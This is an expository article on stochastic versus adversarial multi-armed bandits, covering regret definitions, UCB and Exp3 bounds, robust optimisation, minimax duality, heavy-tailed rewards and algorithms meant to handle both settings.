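# Adversarial and stochastic multi-armed bandits: in what sense one is the robust version of the other

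## Two models of repeated choice, and what regret measures in each

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner chooses repeatedly among K options, called arms, over T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and receives that arm's reward, but never finds out what the other arms would have given. It aims for a large total reward. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. The problem dates to 1933, when William R. Thompson wanted medical trials to shift patients towards the better drug while the trials were still running. Technology companies now use bandit algorithms to choose advertisements, news items and prices.

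In *Bandit Algorithms*, Lattimore and Szepesvári illustrate the trade-off between exploration and exploitation with a gambler who has pulled each of two levers five times and has ten pulls left. The left lever paid 0, 10, 0, 0 and 10 dollars, an average of 4, and the right lever paid 10 dollars once and then nothing, an average of 2. The left lever looks better, but only because of one extra payout. If the gambler now abandons the right lever, any mistake will go undiscovered, but testing it further may lose money without changing the decision.

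The best way to balance exploration and exploitation depends on how the rewards are generated. The stochastic model assumes that each arm's rewards come from a fixed probability distribution. The adversarial model drops the distributions and allows any sequence of bounded rewards. Writers often present the adversarial model as the robust version of the stochastic one. Lattimore and Szepesvári, for example, introduce it for practitioners who doubt the stochastic assumptions and want "something more robust". "Robust" has an exact meaning in optimisation, and by that meaning the description fits the regret but fails badly for the total reward.

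### Rewards from fixed distributions

In a stochastic bandit, each arm i has an unknown reward distribution with mean μᵢ. When the learner picks arm i, it observes a reward drawn from that distribution, independently of all earlier rounds. If μ* is the largest mean, the gap of arm i is Δᵢ = μ* − μᵢ, the expected reward lost each time the learner picks arm i instead of a best arm. Lai and Robbins began the modern analysis of this model in 1985, when they introduced upper confidence bounds, the idea behind the UCB algorithm.

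A learner who knew the means would play the best arm throughout and expect to earn T·μ*. The usual measure of performance is the shortfall from that figure. If Aₜ is the arm picked in round t, the shortfall is

T·μ* − E[ Σₜ μ(Aₜ) ] = Σᵢ Δᵢ · E[Nᵢ],

where Nᵢ is the number of times the learner picks arm i. The right-hand side shows that only the pulls of inferior arms matter. Suppose two arms have means 0.6 and 0.5 and the learner tries the worse one 300 times, on average, in 10,000 rounds. The regret is then 0.1 × 300 = 30, however the individual rewards fell.

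For a given stochastic bandit, T·μ* is a constant, so minimising the regret is the same as maximising the expected reward. Subtracting the constant only makes results easier to compare. This equivalence does not hold when the rewards can be arbitrary.

### Rewards without a distribution

In *Gambling in a rigged casino*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (1995) proposed the adversarial model, which assumes only that rewards lie in a bounded range. One of their motivating examples is routing data packets through a network, where the delay on each route changes with traffic and is unlikely to follow a stationary distribution.

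In each round, the mechanism that sets the rewards, conventionally called the adversary, assigns every arm a number between 0 and 1. The learner picks an arm without seeing the numbers, possibly at random, then receives and observes only that arm's number. An oblivious adversary fixes the whole table of rewards, T rows by K columns, before play begins. With a reactive adversary, each row may depend on the learner's earlier choices, but not on the current one. In the easier full-information setting, the learner still earns only the chosen arm's reward but sees the entire row after each round.

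With no means to refer to, the benchmark has to come from the table itself. Let xₜ(i) be the reward of arm i in round t. The hindsight regret is

maxᵢ Σₜ xₜ(i) − Σₜ xₜ(Aₜ),

the total of the arm that turned out best, minus the learner's total. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, set its expected value beside a weaker quantity, the pseudo-regret:

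maxᵢ E[ Σₜ xₜ(i) − Σₜ xₜ(Aₜ) ].

Pseudo-regret and expected hindsight regret differ in the order of the maximum and the expectation. Pseudo-regret compares the learner with one arm chosen before any randomness is resolved. In expected hindsight regret, the comparison arm is chosen afterwards, so this regret is always at least as large as the pseudo-regret. (Lattimore and Szepesvári instead use "pseudo-regret" for a random quantity, before any averaging.) In a stochastic bandit, the pseudo-regret equals the shortfall from T·μ* given above. Against an oblivious adversary with a fixed table, the two notions agree because the best arm's total is a fixed number.

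Expected hindsight regret and pseudo-regret can differ when the rewards are random. Suppose two arms each pay 1 or 0 on the toss of their own fair coin. Every policy has an expected reward of T/2, so the pseudo-regret is always zero. But after T rounds one arm will usually be ahead by luck. The expected total of the luckier arm is about T/2 + 0.28√T, so the expected hindsight regret is about 28 after 10,000 rounds. No policy could reduce it, even one that saw both arms' rewards after each round. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prefer pseudo-regret for stochastic bandits because luck of order √T would otherwise hide a regret that good algorithms can keep to order log T.

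Regret can still be calculated by the same subtraction against a reactive adversary, but it is harder to interpret. If the learner had played arm i in every round, the adversary would have seen different choices and might have set different rewards. Auer and colleagues called the definition "a bit strange" in this case, but kept it partly because it yields results about repeated games.

### Bounds for one problem and bounds for the worst

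Regret bounds come in two kinds, and a comparison between the models can go wrong by setting one kind against the other. An instance-dependent bound contains features of the particular problem, usually its gaps. For rewards between 0 and 1, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that a version of UCB has pseudo-regret of at most

Σ over inferior arms of ( (2α/Δᵢ)·ln T + α/(α − 2) ),

where α is a setting of the algorithm and must exceed 2. A worst-case bound has to hold for every environment in a class at once, so it can mention T and K but no gaps. The smallest such bound that any policy can achieve is the minimax regret of the class.

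With two arms, 10,000 rounds and α = 3, the bound is roughly 55/Δ + 3. For a gap of 0.2 it is about 279, far below the 2,000 that a learner would lose by always playing the wrong arm. For a gap of 0.01 it is more than 5,500, which is useless because always playing the wrong arm loses only 100. The learner's guarantee is the smaller of the bound and the loss from always playing the wrong arm. It is weakest at a gap of about 0.075, where both are near 745. As T grows, this worst gap shrinks roughly like √(ln T / T), and the guarantee there grows like √(T ln T). UCB therefore has logarithmic regret on every fixed problem, but close to √T regret over the class of all such problems. Lattimore and Szepesvári report that the worst-case regret of any policy, not only UCB, is at least of order √T, even when every reward is 0 or 1 and comes from a fixed distribution.

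In 1995, Auer and colleagues explained why their bounds looked weak compared with the log T of Lai and Robbins. They traced this to two differences in the framework. They measured regret against the rewards that actually occurred, and they let the source of the rewards depend on T, whereas Lai and Robbins held the distributions fixed while T went to infinity. Either difference alone rules out a logarithmic bound, they pointed out, even if the rewards are random and do not depend on the player's choices. Much of the gap that seems to come from facing an adversary therefore comes from using a stricter standard.

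### What robust optimisation would make of a bandit

Robust optimisation and the older stochastic optimisation both deal with problems in which some of the data are uncertain. Stochastic optimisation needs a probability distribution for those data. In robust optimisation, as *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) describes it, the user instead specifies an uncertainty set, which contains all the values the data might take, and looks for a solution that is feasible for every one of them and best in the worst case. This problem is called the robust counterpart of the original.

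There is more than one way to build a robust counterpart. Goerigk and Schöbel (2015), in *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization*, begin with strict robustness. If f(x, ξ) is the loss from decision x when the data are ξ, the strict counterpart minimises the largest value of f(x, ξ) over the uncertainty set. They find this sensible for a bridge, which must stand under any traffic, but impractical for a railway timetable, which would need very large buffers to meet every announced arrival time whatever happened.

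For a bandit, the uncertain data are the table of rewards, and in the adversarial model the obvious uncertainty set is all tables with entries between 0 and 1. The strict counterpart is to find the policy with the largest total reward on the worst table. That table contains only zeros, so every policy earns nothing on it, and even the most careful algorithm ties with one that always pulls the first lever. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, describing a casino that sets its payouts maliciously, observe that the owner would not set all gains to zero, since the gamblers would go elsewhere. The mathematics does not depend on this observation, and the table of zeros stays in the set.

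Statisticians met the same difficulty earlier. Manski's *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* quotes Leonard Savage's 1951 complaint that the worst-case rule is "ultra-pessimistic" and can make any amount of experimentation pointless. Manski illustrates this with a choice between an established treatment with a known success rate and a new one with an unknown rate, after a trial of the new one on N patients. The new treatment might be worse, so the rule that maximises the worst-case success rate keeps everyone on the old treatment, even if all N patients recovered. If the new treatment could have any success rate, a rule that minimises worst-case regret instead comes close to adopting whichever treatment has the better record.

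Goerigk and Schöbel also list this second idea, which they call regret robustness. It minimises the largest value of f(x, ξ) − f*(ξ), where f*(ξ) is the best cost achievable with the data ξ. In a bandit, the corresponding quantity is the best arm's total reward minus the learner's, both on the same table. The table of zeros is now harmless, because the best arm earns nothing either and the regret is zero. Regret is large when some arm gave high rewards and the learner mostly chose arms that gave less. Manski states in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) when the choice of criterion makes no difference. A leading case is when the best achievable result is the same in every state of the world. Within a single stochastic bandit, the benchmark T·μ* is constant in this way, but across all reward tables the best arm's total ranges from 0 to T, so a bound on regret does not guarantee any level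 of reward.

Switching to regret does not make learning worthwhile in every problem. *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015) recounts Giovanni Parmigiani's 1992 reply to Savage, which argued that minimax regret can suffer from the same flaw. Manski also gives a case in which patients differ in a continuous characteristic, nothing links the responses of one kind of patient to those of another, and the minimax-regret rule ignores the data. Showing that regret can be kept small in an adversarial bandit therefore requires a separate proof.

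The adversarial model also fits robust optimisation only loosely, because it uses a weaker benchmark. Read literally, f*(ξ) would be the reward of the best sequence of arms, which takes the largest entry in every row of the table. No learner can guarantee a reward close to that. If a coin toss decides in each round which of two arms gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0, the best sequence earns T, while every learner earns T/2 in expectation. Adversarial bandit theory instead compares the learner with the K policies that play one arm throughout. Lattimore and Szepesvári write that, with this choice, "the stationarity assumption is transported into the definition of regret". The model no longer assumes that one arm is best throughout, but the benchmark is still restricted to playing a single arm.

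### Why the learner tosses a coin

Lattimore and Szepesvári explain the need for randomness with a game of one round and two arms. The learner tells a friend what strategy they will use, and the friend secretly gives each arm a reward of 0 or 1. The learner then carries out the strategy. The table compares a learner who always picks arm 1 with one who tosses a fair coin.

| Rewards (arm 1, arm 2) | Reward of "always arm 1" | Regret of "always arm 1" | Expected reward of the coin | Expected regret of the coin |
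|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Worst case | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Both strategies have a worst-case reward of zero. Flipping the coin halves the worst-case regret, because the friend knows the odds but cannot know how the coin will land. No other odds would do better. If the learner picks arm 1 with probability p, the friend can cause an expected regret of p by rewarding only arm 2, or of 1 − p by rewarding only arm 1, and the larger of these is smallest at p = 1/2.

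Over many rounds a predictable learner fares no better. The adversary can work out each choice in advance and assign reward 0 to that arm and 1 to all the others. The learner then earns nothing, while the best single arm earns at least T(1 − 1/K), which is 5,000 for two arms and 10,000 rounds. An oblivious adversary can do this too, by simulating the learner before play starts. UCB is vulnerable because it is deterministic. Exp3, the standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, draws its arm at random in every round.

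### What changes between the models

The two models differ most visibly in how the rewards arise. In the stochastic model they are drawn from K fixed distributions, while in the adversarial model they come from an arbitrary table or an opponent who reacts to the learner. The benchmarks also differ: stochastic theory compares the learner with the arm that has the highest mean, and adversarial theory with the arm that did best on the realised rewards. The coin-tossing arms above show that these benchmarks can differ by order √T even when no adversary chooses the rewards.

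The adversarial model limits noise by requiring rewards to stay within a known range. Stochastic models often assume less. Lattimore and Szepesvári list classes of bandits whose rewards follow a normal distribution, or merely have finite variance, and such rewards can be unbounded. A guarantee over all reward tables with entries between 0 and 1 therefore does not cover these problems. If the range is finite but wide, rescaling the rewards restores the guarantee, but Auer and colleagues show that for rewards between a and b their regret bound grows by the factor b − a. For rewards between −5 and 5, the bound is ten times as large as for rewards between 0 and 1, even if the arms' means all lie within a few hundredths of each other.

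## A fixed set of arms with bounded rewards: the guarantee carries over

Suppose the K arms stay the same for all T rounds and every reward lies between 0 and 1. If an algorithm's expected regret is below some bound on every reward table, its pseudo-regret is below the same bound in every stochastic bandit with rewards in that range. In this setting, the adversarial model comes closest to being a robust version of the stochastic one. The proof is short, but the guarantee is useful only if some algorithm has a good bound over all tables. Exp3, which Auer and colleagues introduced together with the adversarial model, has such a bound.

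### How Exp3 chooses an arm

Exp3 stands for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". It is easiest to describe in terms of losses. The loss of arm i in round t is yₜ(i) = 1 − xₜ(i), and the regret is the same whether we compute it from rewards or losses. Exp3 keeps an estimated total loss for each arm, starting from zero. In round t it does the following.

1. It gives each arm i the probability Pₜ(i) = exp(−η·L̂ₜ₋₁(i)) / Σⱼ exp(−η·L̂ₜ₋₁(j)). Here L̂ₜ₋₁(i) is the arm's estimated total loss so far, and η is a positive number known as the learning rate.
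2. It draws an arm Aₜ with these probabilities and observes that arm's loss.
3. It estimates every arm's loss in this round. For the chosen arm, the estimate ŷₜ(i) is the observed loss divided by Pₜ(i). For all other arms it is zero.
4. It adds the estimates to the running totals.

Step 3, known as importance weighting, produces estimates that are right on average, even though an arm that Exp3 doesn't play gets the best possible score. For example, an arm with loss 0.6 and probability 1/4 receives the estimate 2.4 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.6. But the estimates are noisy, especially for arms that are rarely played. If an arm has probability 1/100 and loss 1, its estimate is 0 in 99 rounds out of 100 and 100 in the remaining one.

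The learning rate controls how quickly Exp3 shifts its choices in response to these noisy totals. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, the theoretically recommended rate is about 0.0083. If the first arm drawn gives zero reward, its estimated loss is 1/0.5 = 2, and its probability falls only from 0.5 to 0.496. Once the two estimated totals are 500 apart, Exp3 picks the arm with the lower total about 98.5% of the time. With a higher rate, Exp3 would favor one arm sooner, but with more risk that the arm only looked better because of noise.

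### Why its regret is at most √(2TK ln K)

Lattimore and Szepesvári, and also Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, prove that Exp3 with η = √(2 ln K / (TK)) has expected regret of at most √(2TK ln K) on every table. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 167.

The proof follows the sum of the weights, Wₜ = Σⱼ exp(−η·L̂ₜ(j)), which starts at K and shrinks as estimated losses build up. At the end, the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so for every arm i

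exp(−η·L̂_T(i)) ≤ W_T.

If some arm has a small estimated loss, then, the sum cannot have shrunk very far. The next step is to find how much it shrinks in a single round. By the definition of the probabilities,

Wₜ / Wₜ₋₁ = Σⱼ Pₜ(j)·exp(−η·ŷₜ(j)).

Two standard inequalities apply here: e⁻ᶻ ≤ 1 − z + z²/2 for z ≥ 0, and 1 + z ≤ eᶻ for every z. Together they show that the ratio is at most

exp( −η·Σⱼ Pₜ(j)·ŷₜ(j) + (η²/2)·Σⱼ Pₜ(j)·ŷₜ(j)² ).

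Only the chosen arm has a non-zero estimate. The first sum is therefore exactly the loss that the learner suffered, yₜ(Aₜ). The second sum equals yₜ(Aₜ)²/Pₜ(Aₜ), and since no loss exceeds 1, this is at most Σⱼ ŷₜ(j). Multiplying the ratios over all rounds, taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

Σₜ yₜ(Aₜ) − L̂_T(i) ≤ (ln K)/η + (η/2)·Σₜ Σⱼ ŷₜ(j).

We now average over the learner's random draws. Because the estimates are right on average, L̂_T(i) becomes the true total loss of arm i, and the double sum becomes the total of all the losses in the table, which is at most TK. The expected regret against arm i is therefore at most (ln K)/η + ηTK/2. This holds for every arm, including the best one. The first term reflects the slow start from equal weights, and the second reflects the noise in the estimates. The recommended η makes the two terms equal, at about 83 each in the example.

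This choice of η requires knowing T in advance. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that a decreasing rate, √(ln K / (tK)) in round t, removes this requirement but raises the bound to 2√(TK ln K), or about 235. If the learner could see every arm's reward after each round, the same exponential weights would have a bound of √(T ln K / 2), or about 59. All these bounds are on regret averaged over the learner's own random draws, and a single run of Exp3 can do much worse.

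### From every table to every stochastic bandit

Now take any stochastic bandit with rewards between 0 and 1. Imagine drawing the rewards of all K arms for all T rounds before play begins and writing them in a table X. The learner sees one entry in each row, so it cannot tell whether the rewards were there from the start or arose on the spot. A stochastic bandit is in this sense an adversarial bandit with a randomly drawn table. Lattimore and Szepesvári then need only one line:

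maxᵢ E[ Σₜ Xₜ(i) − Σₜ Xₜ(Aₜ) ] ≤ E[ maxᵢ Σₜ Xₜ(i) − Σₜ Xₜ(Aₜ) ] ≤ the largest expected regret on any table.

The left-hand side is the pseudo-regret and the middle is the expected hindsight regret. The first inequality holds because the maximum of an average is at most the average of the maximum. For example, if two fair coins are each tossed once, with reward 1 for heads and 0 for tails, each coin's average reward is 1/2, but the larger of the two rewards averages 3/4. The second inequality holds because an average over tables cannot exceed the worst table's value.

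Exp3's pseudo-regret is therefore at most 167 in every two-armed stochastic bandit over 10,000 rounds, whatever the gap and the shape of the distributions. The argument does not require the table's entries to be independent or an arm to keep the same distribution, so it also holds when the arms' rewards rise and fall together or their means drift, as long as the table does not depend on the learner's choices. But the comparison is still with the best single arm, which may be a poor standard when means drift.

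A good stochastic bound does not imply a good adversarial one. UCB has good stochastic bounds, but in the same example a table of rewards built against it can force a regret of 5,000.

If the learner knows that the rewards are stochastic, the transferred bound may also be weaker than a specialised one. With a gap of 0.2 and a million rounds, the bound for Exp3 is about 1,665, while the UCB bound with α = 3 is about 418 because it grows only logarithmically with T.

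### How much the inequality can lose

If two arms each pay on the toss of a fair coin, then over 10,000 rounds the first quantity in the chain is zero and the second is about 28, whatever the policy. The 28 arises because the larger of the two arms' totals exceeds their average by half the distance between them. The difference between the totals has a standard deviation of √(T/2), or about 71. The average distance is about 0.8 times that, or 56, and half of it is 28.

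The same coins limit what any algorithm can achieve against an adversary. *Bayesian Algorithms for Adversarial Online Learning* (2025) calls an adversary "equalizing" if the learner's expected regret is the same whatever algorithm it uses, and points out that such an adversary gives a lower bound. If the regret averages 28 over all possible sequences of tosses, then it is at least 28 on some sequence, so no bound that holds for all two-armed tables of this length can be smaller. Every adversarial guarantee must therefore allow for some luck that the stochastic benchmark leaves out.

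With K fair coins, the luckiest arm finishes ahead of the average by roughly √(T ln K / 2) when K is large. This gap grows very slowly with K, and a learner that sees every arm's reward each round can guarantee regret of about the same size. The coins therefore don't show how much regret grows with the number of arms when the learner sees only one reward per round, and an example that does needs arms that differ.

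### The lower bound goes the other way

The chain of inequalities also shows that the adversarial worst case is at least as bad as the stochastic one, so any lower bound for stochastic bandits with rewards between 0 and 1 is also a lower bound for adversarial bandits. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that for every policy there is a stochastic bandit, with all rewards either 0 or 1, on which its pseudo-regret is at least √(KT)/20.

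In the lower-bound construction, one secret arm gives reward 1 with probability (1 + Δ)/2 and the others with probability (1 − Δ)/2, so the gap is Δ. Detecting a gap of Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² pulls. With T rounds and K arms, the learner can pull each arm only about T/K times, so it is likely to miss a gap of order √(K/T) on at least one arm. If that arm is the secret one, the learner spends most rounds on other arms and loses Δ on average in each, for a total of about TΔ, or order √(KT). Setting Δ near √(K/T) makes this loss largest, because the learner would find the arm sooner if the gap were larger and lose less per round if it were smaller.

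With ten arms and 10,000 rounds, √(K/T) is about 0.032. If the learner tries each arm 1,000 times, 0.032 is only two standard errors of an arm's average reward. The lower bound is about 16, and Exp3's upper bound is about 679. Both bounds grow with T at the same rate, but for a problem of a given size they are far apart.

They also differ by a factor of √(ln K). Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that Audibert and Bubeck removed this factor in 2009 with an algorithm called INF, which replaces the exponential weights with weights that fall off as a power of the estimated loss. INF's pseudo-regret is of order √(KT). This is also an upper bound for stochastic bandits by the transfer argument, so the minimax regret is of order √(KT) in both models.

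For this step, the rewards in the lower bound have to lie in the adversary's range. Lattimore and Szepesvári also prove a lower bound of √((K − 1)T)/27 with normally distributed rewards, but those can take any value, so only the version with rewards of 0 and 1 carries over. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi know of no other technique for proving lower bounds for bandits. The hardest adversary anyone had exhibited, up to a constant, thus set the rewards by flipping a coin for each arm, with one coin slightly biased.

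### Why an adversary gains so little

An adversary may read the learner's program and fill in the table accordingly, so it is surprising that this power is worth no more than a constant factor. Game theory offers an explanation. Let the learner choose a randomised policy, let the adversary choose a table, and let the regret be what the learner pays the adversary. Writing R(π, x) for the expected regret of policy π on table x, the minimax theorem gives

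min over π of max over x of R(π, x) = max over Q of min over π of E[ R(π, X) ],

where X is a table drawn from Q. On the left, the learner commits to a policy first and the adversary answers with the worst table. On the right, the adversary first announces a prior Q, which is a probability distribution over whole tables, and the learner answers with the best policy for it. Bubeck, Koren and colleagues (2015), in *Bandit Convex Optimization*, prove the equality for games in which the learner picks a point and suffers a convex loss, and Lattimore and Szepesvári state it for K-armed tables. Seeing the learner's policy in advance therefore gives the adversary nothing that it could not obtain from a well-chosen prior that the learner knows.

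In the game with one round and two arms, a learner who tosses a fair coin has an expected regret of at most 1/2. If the adversary announces that it will reward exactly one arm, chosen with equal probability, every policy has an average regret of 1/2, which matches that upper bound.

The theorem is simplest when there are finitely many tables, and allowing only rewards of 0 and 1 ensures this without loss of generality. Lattimore and Szepesvári set this reduction as an exercise, and the transfer argument solves it. A learner that receives a reward of 0.7 can record a 1 with probability 0.7 and a 0 otherwise. It then plays as if on a random table of zeros and ones whose expected entries are the original rewards. Its regret on the original table is at most its expected regret on the random one, again because the maximum of an average is at most the average of the maximum.

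Duality also gives an upper bound on the adversarial regret, because it is enough to find a good policy for each prior. One such policy is Thompson sampling, from Thompson's 1933 paper, which in each round picks each arm with the probability that the arm is best, given the prior and the rewards so far. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that its average regret is at most √(TK ln K / 2) under any prior. For two arms and 10,000 rounds this is about 83, half of Exp3's bound.

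Their proof measures the learner's uncertainty about which arm will finish best by its entropy, which is at most ln K. In each round, the expected regret is at most the square root of the product of K/2 and the expected fall in this entropy. The learner therefore expects to learn a lot in any round where it expects to lose a lot. The total expected fall cannot exceed ln K, and the sum of the square roots is largest when the fall is spread evenly over the rounds, which gives the bound. Russo and Van Roy developed this argument for rewards that are independent across rounds, and Bubeck and colleagues found that it extends to arbitrary priors "with essentially no modifications". The bound depends on how much there is to learn about the K arms and does not assume that their reward distributions are fixed.

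A refinement by Lattimore and Szepesvári gives a bound of √(2KT) for any prior, which is smaller than the earlier bound when there are at least 55 arms. Together with the lower bound of √(KT)/20, it shows that the adversarial minimax regret is less than 30 times the stochastic one whenever there are more rounds than arms.

### The worst prior and the policies that answer it

Duality replaces the adversary with a random table of rewards, but not with a stochastic bandit. Bubeck and colleagues stress that the prior covers the whole sequence of rounds and can link them in any way. With many arms, the prior must link rounds to force as much regret as the adversary can. If the rounds were independent under the prior, the learner could learn nothing about later rewards from past ones. It could play the arm with the highest mean in each round, and its expected hindsight regret would be due to luck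 alone, at most √(T ln K / 2). For large K, this is less than the √(KT)/20 that the adversary can force.

The bent coin gives an example of such a link. The adversary picks the secret arm at random before play, so a run of wins on arm 3 makes further wins on arm 3 more likely. Once the secret arm is known, the rounds are independent. Other priors link the rounds in more complicated ways, for example by letting an arm do well for a thousand rounds and badly afterwards. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computes worst-case priors within the stochastic model, for arms that pay 0 or 1. These priors treat the arms symmetrically, and the paper conjectures that a worst-case prior makes the arms as hard to tell apart as possible.

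A policy that is optimal for the worst prior may still do badly against an adversary. In the one-round game, "always arm 1" is optimal against the announced prior because every policy is, yet its regret is 1 when only arm 2 gives a reward. The problem is more severe in longer games. A randomised policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and its average regret is a weighted mean of theirs, so for every prior some deterministic policy does at least as well. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, some deterministic policy therefore has average regret of at most 83 under the worst prior. But because its choices are predictable, its regret is at least 5,000 on some table that has little weight under the prior.

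*Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) also warns that a method that achieves small regret for any prior, but has to know the prior, is not an algorithm for the adversarial setting. Bubeck and colleagues accepted this limitation. They used duality to prove that a learner who chooses points in an interval and suffers convex losses has some strategy with regret of order at most √T·log T, but they did not construct the strategy. The best previous bound was of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

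*Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning* (Xu and Zeevi, 2023) builds an algorithm from these ideas, called adaptive posterior sampling. The algorithm starts with equal probabilities for all arms. In each round it searches for the belief about the rewards and the best arm that has the highest score. A belief's score is the regret it implies, minus a term for the information the learner would gain and a term for moving away from the current probabilities. The algorithm then draws an arm and updates the chosen belief by Bayes' rule. It keeps only the resulting probability that each arm is best, and uses these as the sampling probabilities for the next round. Against an adversary, its regret is of order √(KT log K), the same as for Exp3. Because it chooses a new belief every round, it doesn't need a prior, which the adversary could contradict.

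### What goes wrong without a bounded range

The transfer argument requires only that the average rewards exist, but the adversarial bound requires bounded rewards. If the one-round game is played for M dollars instead of one, the best worst-case regret is M/2, so with no limit on M there is no finite bound to transfer. The proof for Exp3 uses the range twice. The first exponential inequality requires nonnegative losses, and the step that removes the square requires losses of at most 1. Lattimore and Szepesvári mention that Allenberg and colleagues studied adversarial bandits with unbounded rewards in 2006 and obtained some positive results, which were "necessarily much weaker".

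If rewards have light tails, the guarantee weakens only to a limited extent. Suppose two arms have normally distributed rewards with standard deviation 1 and means between 0 and 1. Over 10,000 rounds, the chance that any entry in the table lies more than five standard deviations from its mean is about 1%. A learner can therefore clip rewards to [−5, 6] with almost no effect on the averages, rescale them to [0, 1], and run Exp3. The clipped rewards have a range of 11, so the regret bound grows from 167 to about 1,830. This is still less than T, but it depends on the range, whereas the bounds for algorithms designed for such rewards depend on the standard deviation.

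With heavy tails, the rate itself changes. The usual assumption is that E[|X|^(1+ε)] is at most some number θ, for an ε between 0 and 1. At ε = 1 this limits the second moment, and for smaller ε the variance may be infinite. As Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, set out, the lower bound for bandits is then of order

θ^(1/(1+ε)) · K^(ε/(1+ε)) · T^(1/(1+ε)),

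where bounded rewards gave √(KT). The two have the same order in K and T at ε = 1. At ε = 1/2, the heavy-tailed regret grows like T^(2/3).

For example, suppose ε = 1/2 and θ = 1, and one arm pays 400 with probability 1/8,000 and otherwise nothing, while the other always pays nothing. The first arm meets the assumption because its average of |X|^1.5 is exactly 1, and the gap between the arms is 400/8,000 = 0.05. A learner who tries each arm 5,000 times has a better than even chance of never seeing the reward of 400, which would leave it no reason to prefer either arm. If the rewards were 0 and 1 with near even odds, the same gap after the same number of trials would be about five standard errors and easy to detect. Rescaling does not help, because the range of 400 raises the bound for Exp3 to about 66,600, while always playing the wrong arm for all 10,000 rounds loses only 500 on average.

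The guarantees for the two models can agree again if the adversary must obey the same limit on moments. The adversary then chooses a distribution for each arm in each round, instead of arbitrary numbers. *Heavy-tailed Linear Bandits* (Zhao, Ito and Li, 2025) gives an algorithm whose regret against such an adversary matches the stochastic lower bound, up to logarithmic factors at most. The algorithm clips extreme losses, which makes its estimates stable but biased, and corrects for the bias with a bonus. Most earlier work also assumed that the best arm's losses above any given absolute value average zero or more, which Zhao and colleagues note is hard to verify in practice. An algorithm by Cheng and colleagues (2024) avoided this assumption, but its bound had extra logarithmic factors.

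The learner may also not know how heavy the tails are. According to Shibukawa and Ito, Genalti and colleagues (2024) showed that, without further assumptions, no bandit algorithm can match the lower bound when ε or θ is unknown. But Shibukawa and Ito show that if the learner sees the losses of all options after each round, one algorithm reaches the best possible rate without knowing either.

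## One algorithm for random and adversarial rewards

UCB has regret of order log T on any fixed stochastic bandit, and Exp3 has regret of order √T on every reward table. A learner who does not know how the rewards arise would like both guarantees from a single algorithm, but UCB can miss almost all of the available reward on a very simple table, and Exp3's regret improves little when the problem is easy. Researchers first asked in 2012 whether one algorithm could achieve both rates, and they found one six years later.

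### How UCB works, and a pattern that defeats it

UCB gives each arm a score, called its index, and plays the arm with the highest index. In the version that Lattimore and Szepesvári analyse, adapted to rewards between 0 and 1, the index of an arm after N pulls is

average reward so far + √(ln T / N).

UCB begins by trying every arm once, because an untried arm has an infinite index. The second term of the index is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the arm is pulled more. In a game of 10,000 rounds, the bonus is about 0.30 after 100 pulls and 0.06 after 2,500.

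With high probability, every arm's average stays within one bonus of its true mean. The best arm's index is then at least μ*, and the index of an inferior arm i is at most μᵢ plus twice its bonus. UCB can therefore play arm i only while twice the bonus is at least Δᵢ, which means while N ≤ 4 ln T/Δᵢ². Each of these pulls costs Δᵢ. After a small allowance for the rare cases in which an average strays further, the regret is at most

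Σ over inferior arms of ( (4 ln T)/Δᵢ + 3Δᵢ ).

Lattimore and Szepesvári have 16 in place of 4, because they allow for noise with twice the spread.

The argument fails if the averages do not settle near a fixed mean. Suppose arm 1 gives a reward of 0 in odd rounds and 1 in even rounds, and arm 2 does the reverse. UCB plays arm 1 in round 1 and arm 2 in round 2, and receives 0 both times. Both averages are zero, so UCB plays the arm with fewer pulls and, if it breaks ties in favour of arm 1, keeps alternating. Its total reward after 10,000 rounds is 0, while playing either arm throughout would have given 5,000. Rewards that happen to cycle every two rounds can cause this without a malicious opponent.

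For every deterministic policy, there is a table of this kind that, in each round, gives a reward of 0 to the arm the policy is about to play and 1 to the others. The policy's total reward is then 0. It plays at least one of the K arms in at most T/K of the T rounds, and that arm has a reward of 1 in all the other rounds, so the regret is at least T(1 − 1/K). With ten arms and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 9,000.

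Randomising is necessary but not always enough. *Tsallis-INF* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2018) reports experiments in which all the arms' means moved up and down together while the gaps between them stayed constant. UCB1 (a standard version of UCB) and Thompson sampling both had almost linear regret in some of these environments, even though Thompson sampling draws its arms at random. Thompson sampling's usual prior assumes fixed means, so its guarantee on average under that prior does not apply.

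### Exp3 on an easy problem

In their textbook, Lattimore and Szepesvári suggest an experiment with two arms that give rewards of 0 or 1, with means of 0.50 and 0.55, over 100,000 rounds. A learner who always plays the worse arm has a regret of 5,000. The guaranteed upper bound on regret is 527 for Exp3 and 921 for UCB, so anyone who compared only these bounds would choose Exp3. The textbook plots Exp3's average regret for a range of learning rates on an axis marked from 100 to 250.

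The comparison changes in longer games. If Exp3's estimated losses always equalled their averages, the worse arm's total estimated loss would exceed the better arm's by Δt after t rounds, and Exp3 would play the worse arm with probability 1/(1 + exp(ηΔt)). In a long enough game, this gives a total regret of about (ln 2)/η, whatever the gap. With the recommended η for two arms, this is √(T ln 2), and noise in the estimates increases it. Zimmert and Seldin derive a lower bound from the work of Lai and Robbins. For two arms with means near 1/2, any algorithm that performs reasonably on all stochastic bandits has a long-run regret of at least about ln T/(2Δ). The table shows these quantities for a gap of 0.05.

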